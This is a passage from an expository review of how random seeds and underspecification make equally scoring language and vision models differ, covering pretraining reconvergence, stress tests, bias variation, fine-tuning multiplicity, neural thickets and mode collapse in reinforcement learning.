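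It is less clear why the runs began to reconverge around step 2,000. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that induction heads form at about this time. These parts of the network find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The researchers suggest that induction heads may stabilize training. But the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights, also stops rising at about step 2,000, according to *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the study that released most of these runs. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that this warm-up period, when the learning rate is rising, may have affected the early phases.

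Reconvergence was also uneven across tokens. Runs came to agree on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the models' predictions differed more at the end of training than before it began. Loss fell almost continuously on these tokens too, so the predictions improved even though they ended up less alike. One likely reason is that rare tokens contribute little to the average loss.

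Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same pattern when models had to judge which of two sentences was grammatical. They also found the last two phases in BERT, a different kind of language model that learns to fill in hidden words. The available BERT checkpoints start too late in training to show the first two.

### Equal test scores, different stress-test results

An average test score gives unusual cases as little weight as an average loss does. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) build on this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, where they argue that underspecification is common and causes many failures after release.

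They distinguish underspecification from a flaw in the data. In one set of skin photographs, doctors had drawn surgical ink around lesions they judged to be cancerous. A model needs to use the ink to get the best possible score on these photographs, so every training run should have the same fault. In an underspecified setup, different runs can have different faults, and some may have none.

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. Growth of 0.1 per day fits both β = 0.6 with D = 2 and β = 0.15 with D = 20. But at the epidemic's peak, about 1.5% of the population is infected at once with the first pair of values and about 30% with the second. In their simulation, the fitted pair depended on the arbitrary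 starting value for D.

To look for the same problem in neural networks, they trained a model repeatedly with different seeds and checked that the runs scored nearly the same on the standard test. They then compared the runs on stress tests, which use unfamiliar inputs or probe one particular behavior. They looked for variation that was large, hard to predict from the standard score, and too systematic to be luck.

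In vision, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. They also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first been trained on a much bigger collection, JFT-300M. The stress tests included distorted ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in parentheses.

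| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. Choosing the run with the best ImageNet score wouldn't have helped much, since that score was only weakly related to accuracy on the distorted photographs.

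BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, but its runs still varied far more on most stress tests than on ordinary photographs. On photographs with altered contrast, the BiT runs varied even more than the ResNet-50 runs, although ResNet-50 got so few of these photographs right that its scores had less room to vary. All 30 BiT models started from the same pretrained checkpoint and differed only in fine-tuning. Pretraining on more data therefore did not remove underspecification, but the experiment did not measure how much separate pretraining runs at that scale would differ.

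The medical imaging tests also varied only the fine-tuning. Ten models that detect eye disease had similar accuracy on the standard test, but differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of the models were calibrated almost identically on the four familiar camera types but very differently on the new one. Among ten other models, which classify skin conditions, accuracy on one skin type varied more than chance easily explains, though D'Amour and colleagues describe this result as exploratory.

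Variation like this also makes it hard to show that one method is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected standard deviations across seeds reported in medical imaging, which ranged from 0.002 to 0.024 on scales from 0 to 1. If two methods have standard deviations of δ₁ and δ₂ across seeds, this variation adds δ₁² + δ₂² to the variance of the measured difference between one model from each method. Testing on more patients doesn't reduce this term. In their simulations with a standard deviation of 0.01, a one-point advantage was likely to be a false finding no matter how large the test set was. The underlying studies had small test sets, so the true variation between seeds may be lower than reported.

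### Bias that depends on the pretraining run

For language, D'Amour and colleagues did repeat the pretraining. They trained five copies of BERT-Large (340 million parameters) from scratch and fine-tuned each copy 20 times for each of several tasks. On one task, deciding which person a pronoun refers to, all 100 resulting models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then used sentences about people in various occupations to measure how strongly each model linked each occupation to one gender, and correlated these links with the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the 100 models.

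Models that shared a pretraining run tended to follow the gender statistics about equally closely, so much of the variation between models came from pretraining. How closely a model followed them was almost unrelated to its accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.08. An accurate model therefore didn't need strong gender associations, and the accuracy score put little pressure on training to remove them.

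The five pretrained models also differed on StereoSet, a benchmark that combines a score for sensible completions of a text with a score for avoiding stereotyped ones. Their scores spanned 3.35 points, more than those of the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, design and training data. The five models varied more in how often they preferred a stereotype than in how often they preferred a sensible completion to nonsense, which is closer to what pretraining rewards.

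In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained a smaller model, BERT-Base, 25 times. On a similar pronoun test, accuracy was fairly steady at 62.6% ± 1.2 points, but the correlation with occupational statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of this range came from training the final pronoun classifier, which they did five times per model, but the pretraining seed also contributed substantially.

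They then trained each model for another 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped gendered pronouns such as "he" and "she". The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and the range shrank to between 0.0 and 0.4. Accuracy hardly changed. Training data that bore directly on the association thus made the runs more similar than the original data had.

Van der Wal and colleagues also found large differences between seeds on gender-bias benchmarks, but they attribute them to small and poorly made tests rather than to actual differences in bias. This objection partly applies to the BERT results, since the MultiBERTs pronoun test covers only 60 occupations. But if models from the same pretraining run score alike after 20 separate fine-tunings, the pretraining runs do differ on those sentences. It is less certain that they differ in a general gender bias that would show up in other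 situations.

### Stable scores can hide different answers

*PolyPythias* covers 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of the five sizes that Fehlauer and colleagues used. Within each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was consistent across seeds, except for two runs at 410 million parameters that had sudden jumps in loss and sharp drops in performance. Fehlauer and colleagues included one of these two among the five runs they compared at that size, so a typical pair of stable runs may be more similar than the study's average suggests.

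The individual answers were less consistent than the scores. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, perhaps because all the models were still giving the same wrong default answers. By step 10,000 it had fallen to about 0.5, and stayed there until the end of training. If a question has four equally popular answers, a κ of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer 62.5% of the time. The runs' slow reconvergence on ordinary text therefore didn't make their answers to test questions more consistent.

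Runs that learn the same skill at the same pace may still implement it differently. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined how the 14-million-parameter Pythia models learn to distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word. Performance developed very similarly across seeds, but the most important attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between positions in the text, were in different layers.

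Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran the largest repeated pretraining among these studies for *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, using the same data in the same order and varying only the initial weights. At the end of training, the standard deviation of scores across runs was 0.12 percentage points on HellaSwag (a test of choosing a plausible continuation), 0.87 points on a set of difficult science questions, and 1.75 points on a coding test with only 164 problems.

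These figures are small, but they describe total scores. The models averaged 39.7% on the science questions, and two models could reach that score by getting quite different questions right. Totals were less stable in some other runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, even with the data order fixed, though HellaSwag scores and loss on Wikipedia text were relatively stable there too. Averaging over many benchmarks can also hide variation. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds differed by at most 0.5 points in average score but by 1.6 points on a grammar test.

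*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) offers indirect evidence that runs with similar losses make different predictions. For a model with 300 million parameters, the standard deviation of the loss was about 0.008 across seeds, and about the same when only the initial weights or only the data order varied. Combining the predictions of several such runs reduced the loss. As in the midpoint argument, this would not happen if the runs made identical predictions.

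### Abilities that only some runs acquire

A benchmark average can also hide a split between runs that have an ability and runs that lack it, with few in between. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that handled the longer numbers well and a group that handled them poorly. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could easily mistake this for a sudden jump in ability.

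They also tried larger models from the Qwen2.5 family. Full pretraining would have been too expensive, so they gave the final attention layer and the output layer new random weights and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They ran 80 seeds at each of two sizes, with questions making up 10% of the data. The models with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group with accuracy near 0%, which never learned to answer in the required format, and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The models with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around 25% or higher. Every run started with mostly the same weights, so fully separate pretraining runs might differ more.

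The loss on the multiple-choice questions fell into distinct clusters, but this split did not appear in the training loss, which varied smoothly around a single typical value.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a similar pattern in real pretraining runs, using all ten Pythia seeds at each size. One task was to continue a sequence of tokens that had appeared earlier in the text. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten seeds did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

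They traced the timing to attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens a model uses for its next prediction. For each run that acquired an ability, they took the last checkpoint without it and the first checkpoint with it, and copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier model had mainly lacked the right attention patterns. A larger model has more heads, which probably gives it more chances to learn a useful pattern.

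Scale made these abilities more reliable, but they were elementary, and Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested each one on a single example. They leave open whether the same holds for more sophisticated abilities or for models with more than a billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues saw runs split near the size at which an ability first becomes learnable, so in larger models, different and harder abilities may depend on the seed.

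### Whether scale closes the gap on unfamiliar inputs

On familiar text, larger models reconverged faster, as the theory predicts. The effect of scale on unfamiliar inputs is mixed, and the clearest counterexample comes from another experiment by Zhao and colleagues. They trained small models to turn English statements into questions, such as "The dog does bark" into "Does the dog bark?" A model can get this example right by moving either the main auxiliary verb, which is the correct rule in English, or the first auxiliary.

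The two rules differ on a sentence such as "The dog that has eaten does bark". The correct rule gives "Does the dog that has eaten bark?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Has the dog that eaten does bark?" The training data contained no questions that separated the rules, though some of the other sentences favored one or the other. On a test of sentences that do separate them, a model that always follows the correct rule scores 100% and one that always moves the first auxiliary scores 0%.

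With three layers, the 80 runs clustered around 70%, which means they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% but some scored 0%. The larger models had learned more systematic rules, so their behavior on these unfamiliar sentences differed more between runs. Raising the share of sentences that favored the correct rule made runs more likely to learn it, but some still learned the other one even when that share was 100%.

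In the addition experiment, by contrast, larger models were more likely to learn a method that extends to longer numbers. Fitting the training data didn't require such a method either, since one-layer models added numbers of familiar lengths perfectly but never handled longer ones. Scale can therefore change how likely a model is to learn one solution over another that does equally well in training. Sometimes scale leads nearly every run to the same solution, but the training score doesn't guarantee this.

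In D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers, scale seems to reduce disagreement between runs somewhat less on unfamiliar inputs. On ImageNet photographs of object categories that also appear in ObjectNet, two ResNet-50 runs disagreed 24.5% of the time and two BiT runs 9.4%, a 2.6-fold reduction. On ObjectNet, disagreement fell from 50.9% to 25.3%, a twofold reduction. Part of both reductions probably comes from the BiT runs sharing a checkpoint rather than from scale.

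Most of these experiments are tiny by current standards. The Pythia models in the seed studies have at most 410 million parameters and were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whereas the flagship K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion. The public models that Madaan and colleagues used for comparison in 2024 had up to 236 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as the largest of those Pythia models. A much larger dataset probably leaves fewer inputs unfamiliar and includes more examples that separate competing rules. Models might then disagree only in situations so rare that ordinary benchmarks miss them. Stress tests on Madaan and colleagues' ten 7-billion-parameter models would give better evidence about scale, but those checkpoints were not public when van der Wal and colleagues published their study in 2025.

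## Fine-tuning the same model more than once

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can repeat it hundreds of times from a single pretrained model. The resulting copies share nearly all their starting weights, and none moves far from that common start. Even so, they behave alike in only some of the ways that nobody scores, and differ widely in others.

### Why a shared start might make copies alike

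The best evidence for similarity comes from image models. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it more than once on tasks such as reading chest X-rays and recognizing clip art. Two fine-tuned copies shared more of their mistakes than two networks trained on the same task from random weights. On clip art, the distance between the copies' weights was 178, compared with 822 for the networks trained from scratch. On X-rays, the copies' internal features in an early layer had a similarity of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.01 without pretraining. In the last layer the copies' similarity was only 0.16, so the shared start kept early processing much more similar than late processing.

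Neyshabur and colleagues also tested models whose weights lie between those of two trained models. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of the two, then αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B traces a straight line from one to the other as α goes from 1 to 0. (This averages weights, not predictions as in the earlier midpoint argument.) Accuracy stayed high along the whole line between fine-tuned copies, but it collapsed partway between networks trained from scratch, even if both had started from the same random weights. Researchers call a region of low loss with no such collapse a basin. On this picture, pretraining determines which basin a model is in, and fine-tuning only moves the model within it.

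Chance can still affect the result of fine-tuning, which usually adds a new output layer with random weights and shuffles the examples. The dataset may also be too small to distinguish between two ways of doing the task. If the pretrained model already has the features for both, the first few training steps may determine which set the new layer relies on.

### Early experiments with BERT

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured how much these random choices matter. They fine-tuned BERT-Large 2,100 times on four language tasks, combining different initial weights for the output layer with different data orders. The output layer held only 0.0006% of the model's weights, yet its starting values affected the scores about as much as the data order did. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 6.9 percentage points on a task with 2,500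 training examples and 0.28 points on one with 67,000.

These figures overstate how much equally good copies differ. On the three smaller datasets, some runs failed and did about as well as always guessing the most common answer, so they don't belong in the near-optimal set. A small test set also adds variation. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this effect from real differences, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-Base and BERT-Large on one of the same small datasets. The standard deviation of test error was 0.80 points for BERT-Base, but an unlimited test set would have reduced it to an estimated 0.21. For BERT-Large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Most of the larger model's variation was therefore real, and its larger size had made fine-tuning less stable.

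A different experiment showed that copies with nearly identical scores can still differ greatly. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-Base 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new pairs of the same kind. Any two copies agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average, although with error rates near 16% they could have disagreed on almost a third.

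McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, which tests whether models attend to syntax or take shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. Under this shortcut, "the doctor visited the lawyer" would wrongly imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. The lowest-scoring copies followed the shortcut every time, and even the best had not mastered the rule, since guessing would give 50%. The copies were reasonably consistent on five of the test's six main categories. The wide spread was largely confined to the sixth, in which word overlap suggests the wrong answer.

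McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to the loss having many minima that training is equally likely to reach, so the initial weights and the order of the data determine which one it reaches. They suggest using models with stronger built-in biases, or training data that cover more kinds of sentences. The second remedy would score the model on cases where the rules give different answers, and it would apply equally to fine-tuning data that fit two motives.

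Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the same 100 models and found that they fell into more than one basin. There was little or no barrier between copies that relied on word overlap, or between copies that did well on HANS. But the loss on ordinary MNLI examples rose along a line from one group to the other. The groups also differed somewhat in accuracy on ordinary examples, though that gap was tiny compared with the one on HANS.

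More training did not reliably bring the groups together. Juneja and colleagues tracked copies during fine-tuning on a second task, recognizing paraphrased questions. Copies near the boundary that relied on shortcuts tended to drift toward the group that generalized better, while those near the center of either group became more entrenched in it. If optimization pressure means more training steps, it can either reinforce or correct a strategy that a copy picked up by chance early in training.

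### Fine-tuning multiplicity

Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, studied language models that make predictions from tables, such as whether a loan applicant is a good credit risk. The researchers turn each row into sentences giving the value in each column, and fine-tune the model on a few labeled rows. Fine-tuning multiplicity arises when copies of one pretrained model perform equally well but give conflicting predictions for the same row. The set of competing models is

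F_δ = {f : err(f) ≤ err(f₀) + δ},

where f₀ is a reference model with satisfactory accuracy, err is the error rate on test data and δ is the tolerance. This is a near-optimal set with a threshold tied to f₀, restricted to models fine-tuned from the same start.

With δ at two percentage points, Hamman and colleagues fine-tuned 40 copies of T0, an open language model, using different seeds. They measured ambiguity, here the share of rows on which at least two copies disagreed:

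| Dataset | 64 training rows | 128 rows | 512 rows | Average accuracy, 64 to 512 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 10% | 10% | 11% | 83% to 85% |
| German (credit) | 18% | 17% | 23% | 71% to 72% |
| Diabetes | 29% | 13% | 16% | 71% to 78% |
| Bank (marketing) | 11% | 15% | 14% | 66% to 81% |
| Heart (disease) | 6% | 9% | 18% | 78% to 82% |
| Car (evaluation) | 19% | 16% | 8% | 81% to 94% |

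Individual pairs of copies disagreed less, on 2% to 11% of rows. More training data raised accuracy on every dataset but had no consistent effect on disagreement, which tripled on Heart and fell by more than half on Car. The 13% ambiguity for Diabetes is suspect because the paper also gives a discrepancy of 17% for the same 40 copies, and discrepancy can't exceed ambiguity.

Retraining 40 copies to find the disputed cases is expensive, so Hamman and colleagues devised a measure that needs only one. A language model represents its input as a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method draws k random points x₁, …, x_k close to the embedding x and computes

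S(x, f) = average of f(x_i) − average of |f(x) − f(x_i)|,

where f(x) is the probability the model gives its predicted answer. The first term is the model's average confidence in the neighborhood, and the second is a penalty for fluctuation. Suppose a model gives x a probability of 0.9 and four neighbors 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The average is 0.75 and the penalty is 0.15, so S is 0.60. A model that gives x and all four neighbors 0.8 gets an S of 0.80 and counts as more stable, despite being less confident about x itself.

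The measure comes with a guarantee about a target model f̄, whose prediction is the average over the fine-tuned copies:

Pr(f̄(x) ≥ S(x, f) − ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−kε²/32).

The guarantee holds only for ε above a minimum that grows with how far the copies differ from f̄ near x, and it assumes that every copy is smooth. It is also weak for the k = 30 neighbors used in the experiments. With ε = 0.3, the formula guarantees the result with a probability of only about 8%. A 95% guarantee with ε = 0.1 would take roughly 9,600 neighbors. The guarantee also concerns the average copy, so individual copies could still disagree with that average. The smoothness assumption is doubtful too, because Hamman and colleagues' own plots show abrupt, noisy patches where a model's answer flips, and these patches appear in different places for different seeds.

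The measure does considerably better as an empirical predictor. On the Adult data with 128 training rows, its rank correlation with disagreement between pairs of copies was 0.96, compared with 0.62 for the model's confidence. On the German data, confidence predicted disagreement slightly better than the measure did. In a larger dataset on hospital readmissions, 20% of predictions were confident but unstable by this measure. Hamman and colleagues did not retrain the model on that dataset to see how many of those predictions would change.

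### Harmful answers and Greek reasoning

The seed can also affect behavior that the fine-tuning data never address. Fine-tuning on harmless examples often weakens a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much this effect varies between runs. They fine-tuned two small open models on two general instruction datasets without safety questions, using five seeds for each combination. They then gave each copy 440 unsafe requests and had another language model judge its responses. A copy's harmfulness score is the share of requests it fulfilled.

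In the most extreme case, copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored from 0.73 to 0.82 after four passes through the same data. That gap is about 40 of the 440 requests. Some of it may come from randomness in generating the answers, since a single copy's score also changed when Fraser and colleagues repeated the test. But the copies still differed when the researchers turned that randomness off, which left the seed as the only cause.

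Fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful than the original for every combination of model and dataset. Harmfulness rose far less when Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers in the training data with the Llama model's own. The content of the data mainly determined whether safety fell, and the seed influenced how far it fell.

A similar division appears at a larger scale in work by Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, who fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They had spent weeks interpreting accuracy differences between training recipes, each based on single runs, before they retrained one recipe with new seeds. The model was a version of Qwen with 36 billion parameters, of which it uses about 4 billion for each token. On 1,000 Greek questions, three seeds gave:

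| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Omitted the requested answer line | Median length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 152 words |

The range of 7.7 points was larger than every recipe or dataset effect they had measured. They calculated that reliably detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs per recipe. One difference of 6.9 points could still be distinguished from the noise because it was based on 15 independently trained models. The noise itself was estimated from only three runs, so the 95% interval for its standard deviation is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

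All three copies reasoned in Greek, which the original model never did, and their reasoning was similar in length. The training examples demonstrated both habits, which probably explains why the seed made little difference. The low score came with a failure to follow the requested answer format and a collapse on logic questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trace one such collapse to a change in the model's default answer, so a collapse need not mean that the model lost the ability to reason.

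### Neural thickets

Repeated fine-tuning finds only the copies that training happens to reach. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, instead looked directly at the models surrounding a pretrained one. They added a small random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ = 0.001, and tested the altered model without any further training. If s(θ) is the score of a model with weights θ, they define the solution density as

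δ(m) = Pr[s(θ + noise) ≥ s(θ) + m],

the chance that a random change improves the score by at least m.

Gan and Isola tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On grade-school math problems, the share of altered models that matched or beat the original rose from 0% at the smallest size to 64% at the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%. They call a neighborhood full of such models a thicket.

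Some of this growth may occur only because larger models tolerate noise better. If the changes had no real effect, about half of the altered models would still match or beat the original by chance, which is not far below 60%. The share that improved by a clear margin, such as five percentage points, also rose steadily with size, which is better evidence of real improvement.

Gan and Isola measured diversity by ranking 500 altered models on each of seven tasks, including math, programming, story writing and chemistry. Their measure, spectral discordance, is one minus the average correlation between the rankings for different tasks. It is near 0 if the same models do best at everything, and near 1 if success on one task doesn't predict success on another. Discordance rose with model size, and changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others. Gan and Isola conclude that the neighborhood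 contains specialists rather than better all-round models. However, random errors in the scores also lower these correlations. If the altered versions of large models differ less in real ability, these errors alone would make their rankings look more discordant.

The thickets are useful in practice. Gan and Isola sampled up to 5,000 altered models, kept the 50 that did best on 200 training examples, and took a majority vote of their answers. This raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 79.8% to 87.1% on the grade-school problems, and across tasks it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods given equal training compute. Much of that advantage comes from voting, since the reinforcement learning methods also improved with majority voting.

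The individual specialists are less impressive. In a stricter breakdown of the same model's results, 19.0% of all the test problems became correct only because the answer was now in the required format, while 12.3% went from a wrong answer to a right one. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) looked for one good altered model instead of a committee. In one search on the grade-school problems, the best of 200 candidates reached 88% on the questions used to select them, but among the top-ranked candidates, higher selection scores did not bring higher scores on two other sets of questions. On harder math problems, the search raised the selection score by several points, but the selected model scored slightly below the original on the test. Some apparent specialists therefore did well only by luck on the 200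 questions used to select them.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the large gains from selection and voting without changing any weights, in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. A language model scores every possible next token before choosing one. The researchers gave each copy of the model its own random bias, which raised some tokens' scores, lowered others', and stayed the same for every question. On a set of competition math problems, selecting and voting among these copies raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%. The same number of models with altered weights reached 74.7%, and voting among varied answers sampled from the original model reached 77.7%.

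This weakens the idea that the gains come from distinct skills stored in nearby weights. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out such structure, and their language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters, much smaller than Gan and Isola's largest model. A copy with biased token scores is still a different policy from the original. Whichever explanation is right, many slightly different policies can do about equally well on a task, even if they differ more in wording than in knowledge.

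### Whether larger models reach a wider set

Solution density, like the Rashomon ratio, is the share of a class of models that passes a threshold. Here the class is a small neighborhood of one pretrained model, and the threshold is that model's own score, which usually rises with model size. A higher density at 32 billion parameters therefore means a larger share of nearby models passes a higher threshold. If we take the measurements at face value, scale widens the set of good models near the pretrained model.

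Ordinary fine-tuning may not reach more of them. Random sampling spreads out over the neighborhood by design, while fine-tuning follows the slope of the loss and could end in the same small part of a large thicket every time. The seed experiments don't settle this. BERT-Large varied more than BERT-Base, but largely because its fine-tuning was unstable, and the Greek study repeated only one recipe at one model size. A direct test would fine-tune models of several sizes with many seeds, keep the copies with equal scores, and compare them on tasks that weren't scored during fine-tuning.

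Thickets are compatible with the finding that larger pretraining runs reconverge more quickly, because the two results concern different quantities. Reconvergence is about next-token predictions averaged over ordinary text, while Gan and Isola score whole answers. Tiny differences between predictions can add up over an answer. If a change in the weights alters the preferred token at 1% of positions, a 300-token answer has about a 95% chance of containing at least one altered token, and a single altered token can change the rest of a calculation.

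Opposite changes can also cancel out in the average. An altered model that predicts mathematics slightly better and chemistry slightly worse can have the same pretraining loss as the original. Gan and Isola therefore argue that the loss can be flat around the pretrained weights while performance on individual tasks varies sharply. They reproduced the effect with a small network that learned to continue curves. When the network had trained on many shapes, including waves, lines and steps, random changes to its weights produced many different continuations of a straight line, some better than the original's. When it had trained only on straight lines, it continued them almost perfectly, and so did nearly all the altered versions.

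## How reinforcement learning settles on one of several equal answers

Random changes to a pretrained model's weights reveal many policies that do about equally well. Reinforcement learning doesn't explore them evenly, because it trains on answers from the current policy, which generates some more often than others. Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so shifting probability between equally rewarded correct answers doesn't change it, but training usually ends up favoring one anyway.

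### Three actions, two of them equally good

Suppose the earlier request to name a fruit has only three possible answers: "apple" and "pear", which each earn a reward of 1, and a wrong answer, which earns 0. The policy has one adjustable number for each answer, called a logit and written z_i. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + e^(z_3)).

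The expected reward is J = π_1r_1 + π_2r_2 + π_3r_3. Raising z_i makes answer i more likely and takes probability from all the answers in proportion to their size. The effect on the expected reward is therefore

∂J/∂z_i = π_i r_i − π_i(π_1r_1 + π_2r_2 + π_3r_3) = π_i(r_i − J).

The term r_i − J is the advantage, which is how much better an answer is than the policy's average. Both fruits have the same advantage, 1 − J, which equals π_3, the probability of a wrong answer. But the formula multiplies the advantage by the answer's own probability, so apple's logit rises at a rate of π_1π_3 and pear's at a rate of π_2π_3. The log-odds of apple against pear are z_1 − z_2, and they change at the rate

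(π_1 − π_2)·π_3.

The log-odds move toward apple whenever apple is more likely than pear and wrong answers still occur. If the policy starts with probabilities of 0.12 for apple, 0.08 for pear and 0.80 for the wrong answer, the first step adds 0.096 times the step size to apple's logit and 0.064 times the step size to pear's. Both fruits become more likely, but the log-odds move toward apple by 0.032 times the step size, even though pear is just as good.

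With very small steps, the sum of the logits and the quantity e^(−z_2) − e^(−z_1) both stay constant throughout training. Together they determine the whole policy at any level of reward:

| Expected reward | Apple | Pear | Wrong answer | Apple-to-pear ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (start) | 12% | 8% | 80% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 69% | 21% | 10% | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 89% | 10% | 1% | 8.5 |
| 0.999 | 96% | 4% | 0.1% | 25 |

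The probability of pear rises at first, as both fruits become more likely and the wrong answer less likely, and then it falls. Much of the narrowing happens when there is almost no reward left to gain. If optimization pressure means more training steps, more pressure narrows this policy as long as it makes any mistakes.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) proves a general version of this result. For any two outcomes with probabilities p_i and p_j and advantages a_i and a_j, the log-odds change at the rate p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j. When the rewards are equal, as here, this rate shrinks along with π_3, and the ratio ends up growing only about as fast as the square root of training time. If apple and pear start with exactly equal probabilities, the rate is zero and the exact gradient never separates them. The paper's conclusions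 that collapse is inevitable and that the odds diverge exponentially, which would require a constant rate, are therefore too strong for equal rewards.

### What sampling adds

Computing the exact gradient for a language model would require summing over every possible answer, so training estimates it from a sample. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes K answers to a prompt. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, examine how GRPO treats equally correct answers.

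The process starts when the model happens to sample one correct answer more often than another. Suppose apple and pear are both correct, each has a probability of 10%, and the model writes a group of eight answers. About two thirds of the time, the group will contain more of one than the other. All correct answers in a group have the same advantage, so if the group has two apples and one pear, the update raises apple's logit twice as much as pear's. Apple is then more likely than pear, so it is also more likely to be ahead in the next group.

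An answer whose probability falls well below 1/K mostly drops out of training. An answer with probability π appears in a group of K samples with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K. With K = 8, this is about 8% for an answer with a probability of 1% and under 1% for an answer with a probability of 0.1%. A softmax policy never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so a lucky sample can still revive it, although Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible. An absent answer can also gain a little probability while wrong answers are common, because pushing those down frees up probability for everything else. But it still becomes less likely relative to the correct answers that did appear.

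Lochab and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with 20 possible answers, three of them correct. They ran GRPO five times from each of three starting policies. When the three correct answers started out equally likely, every run collapsed toward one of them, with three runs favoring the same answer and one run favoring each of the others. When the starting probabilities were in the ratio 1.5 to 1.2 to 1, all five runs collapsed toward the answer that started out most likely. The same happened with a ratio of 4 to 2 to 1, but faster. Five runs are too few to establish how reliably a slight lead determines the outcome.

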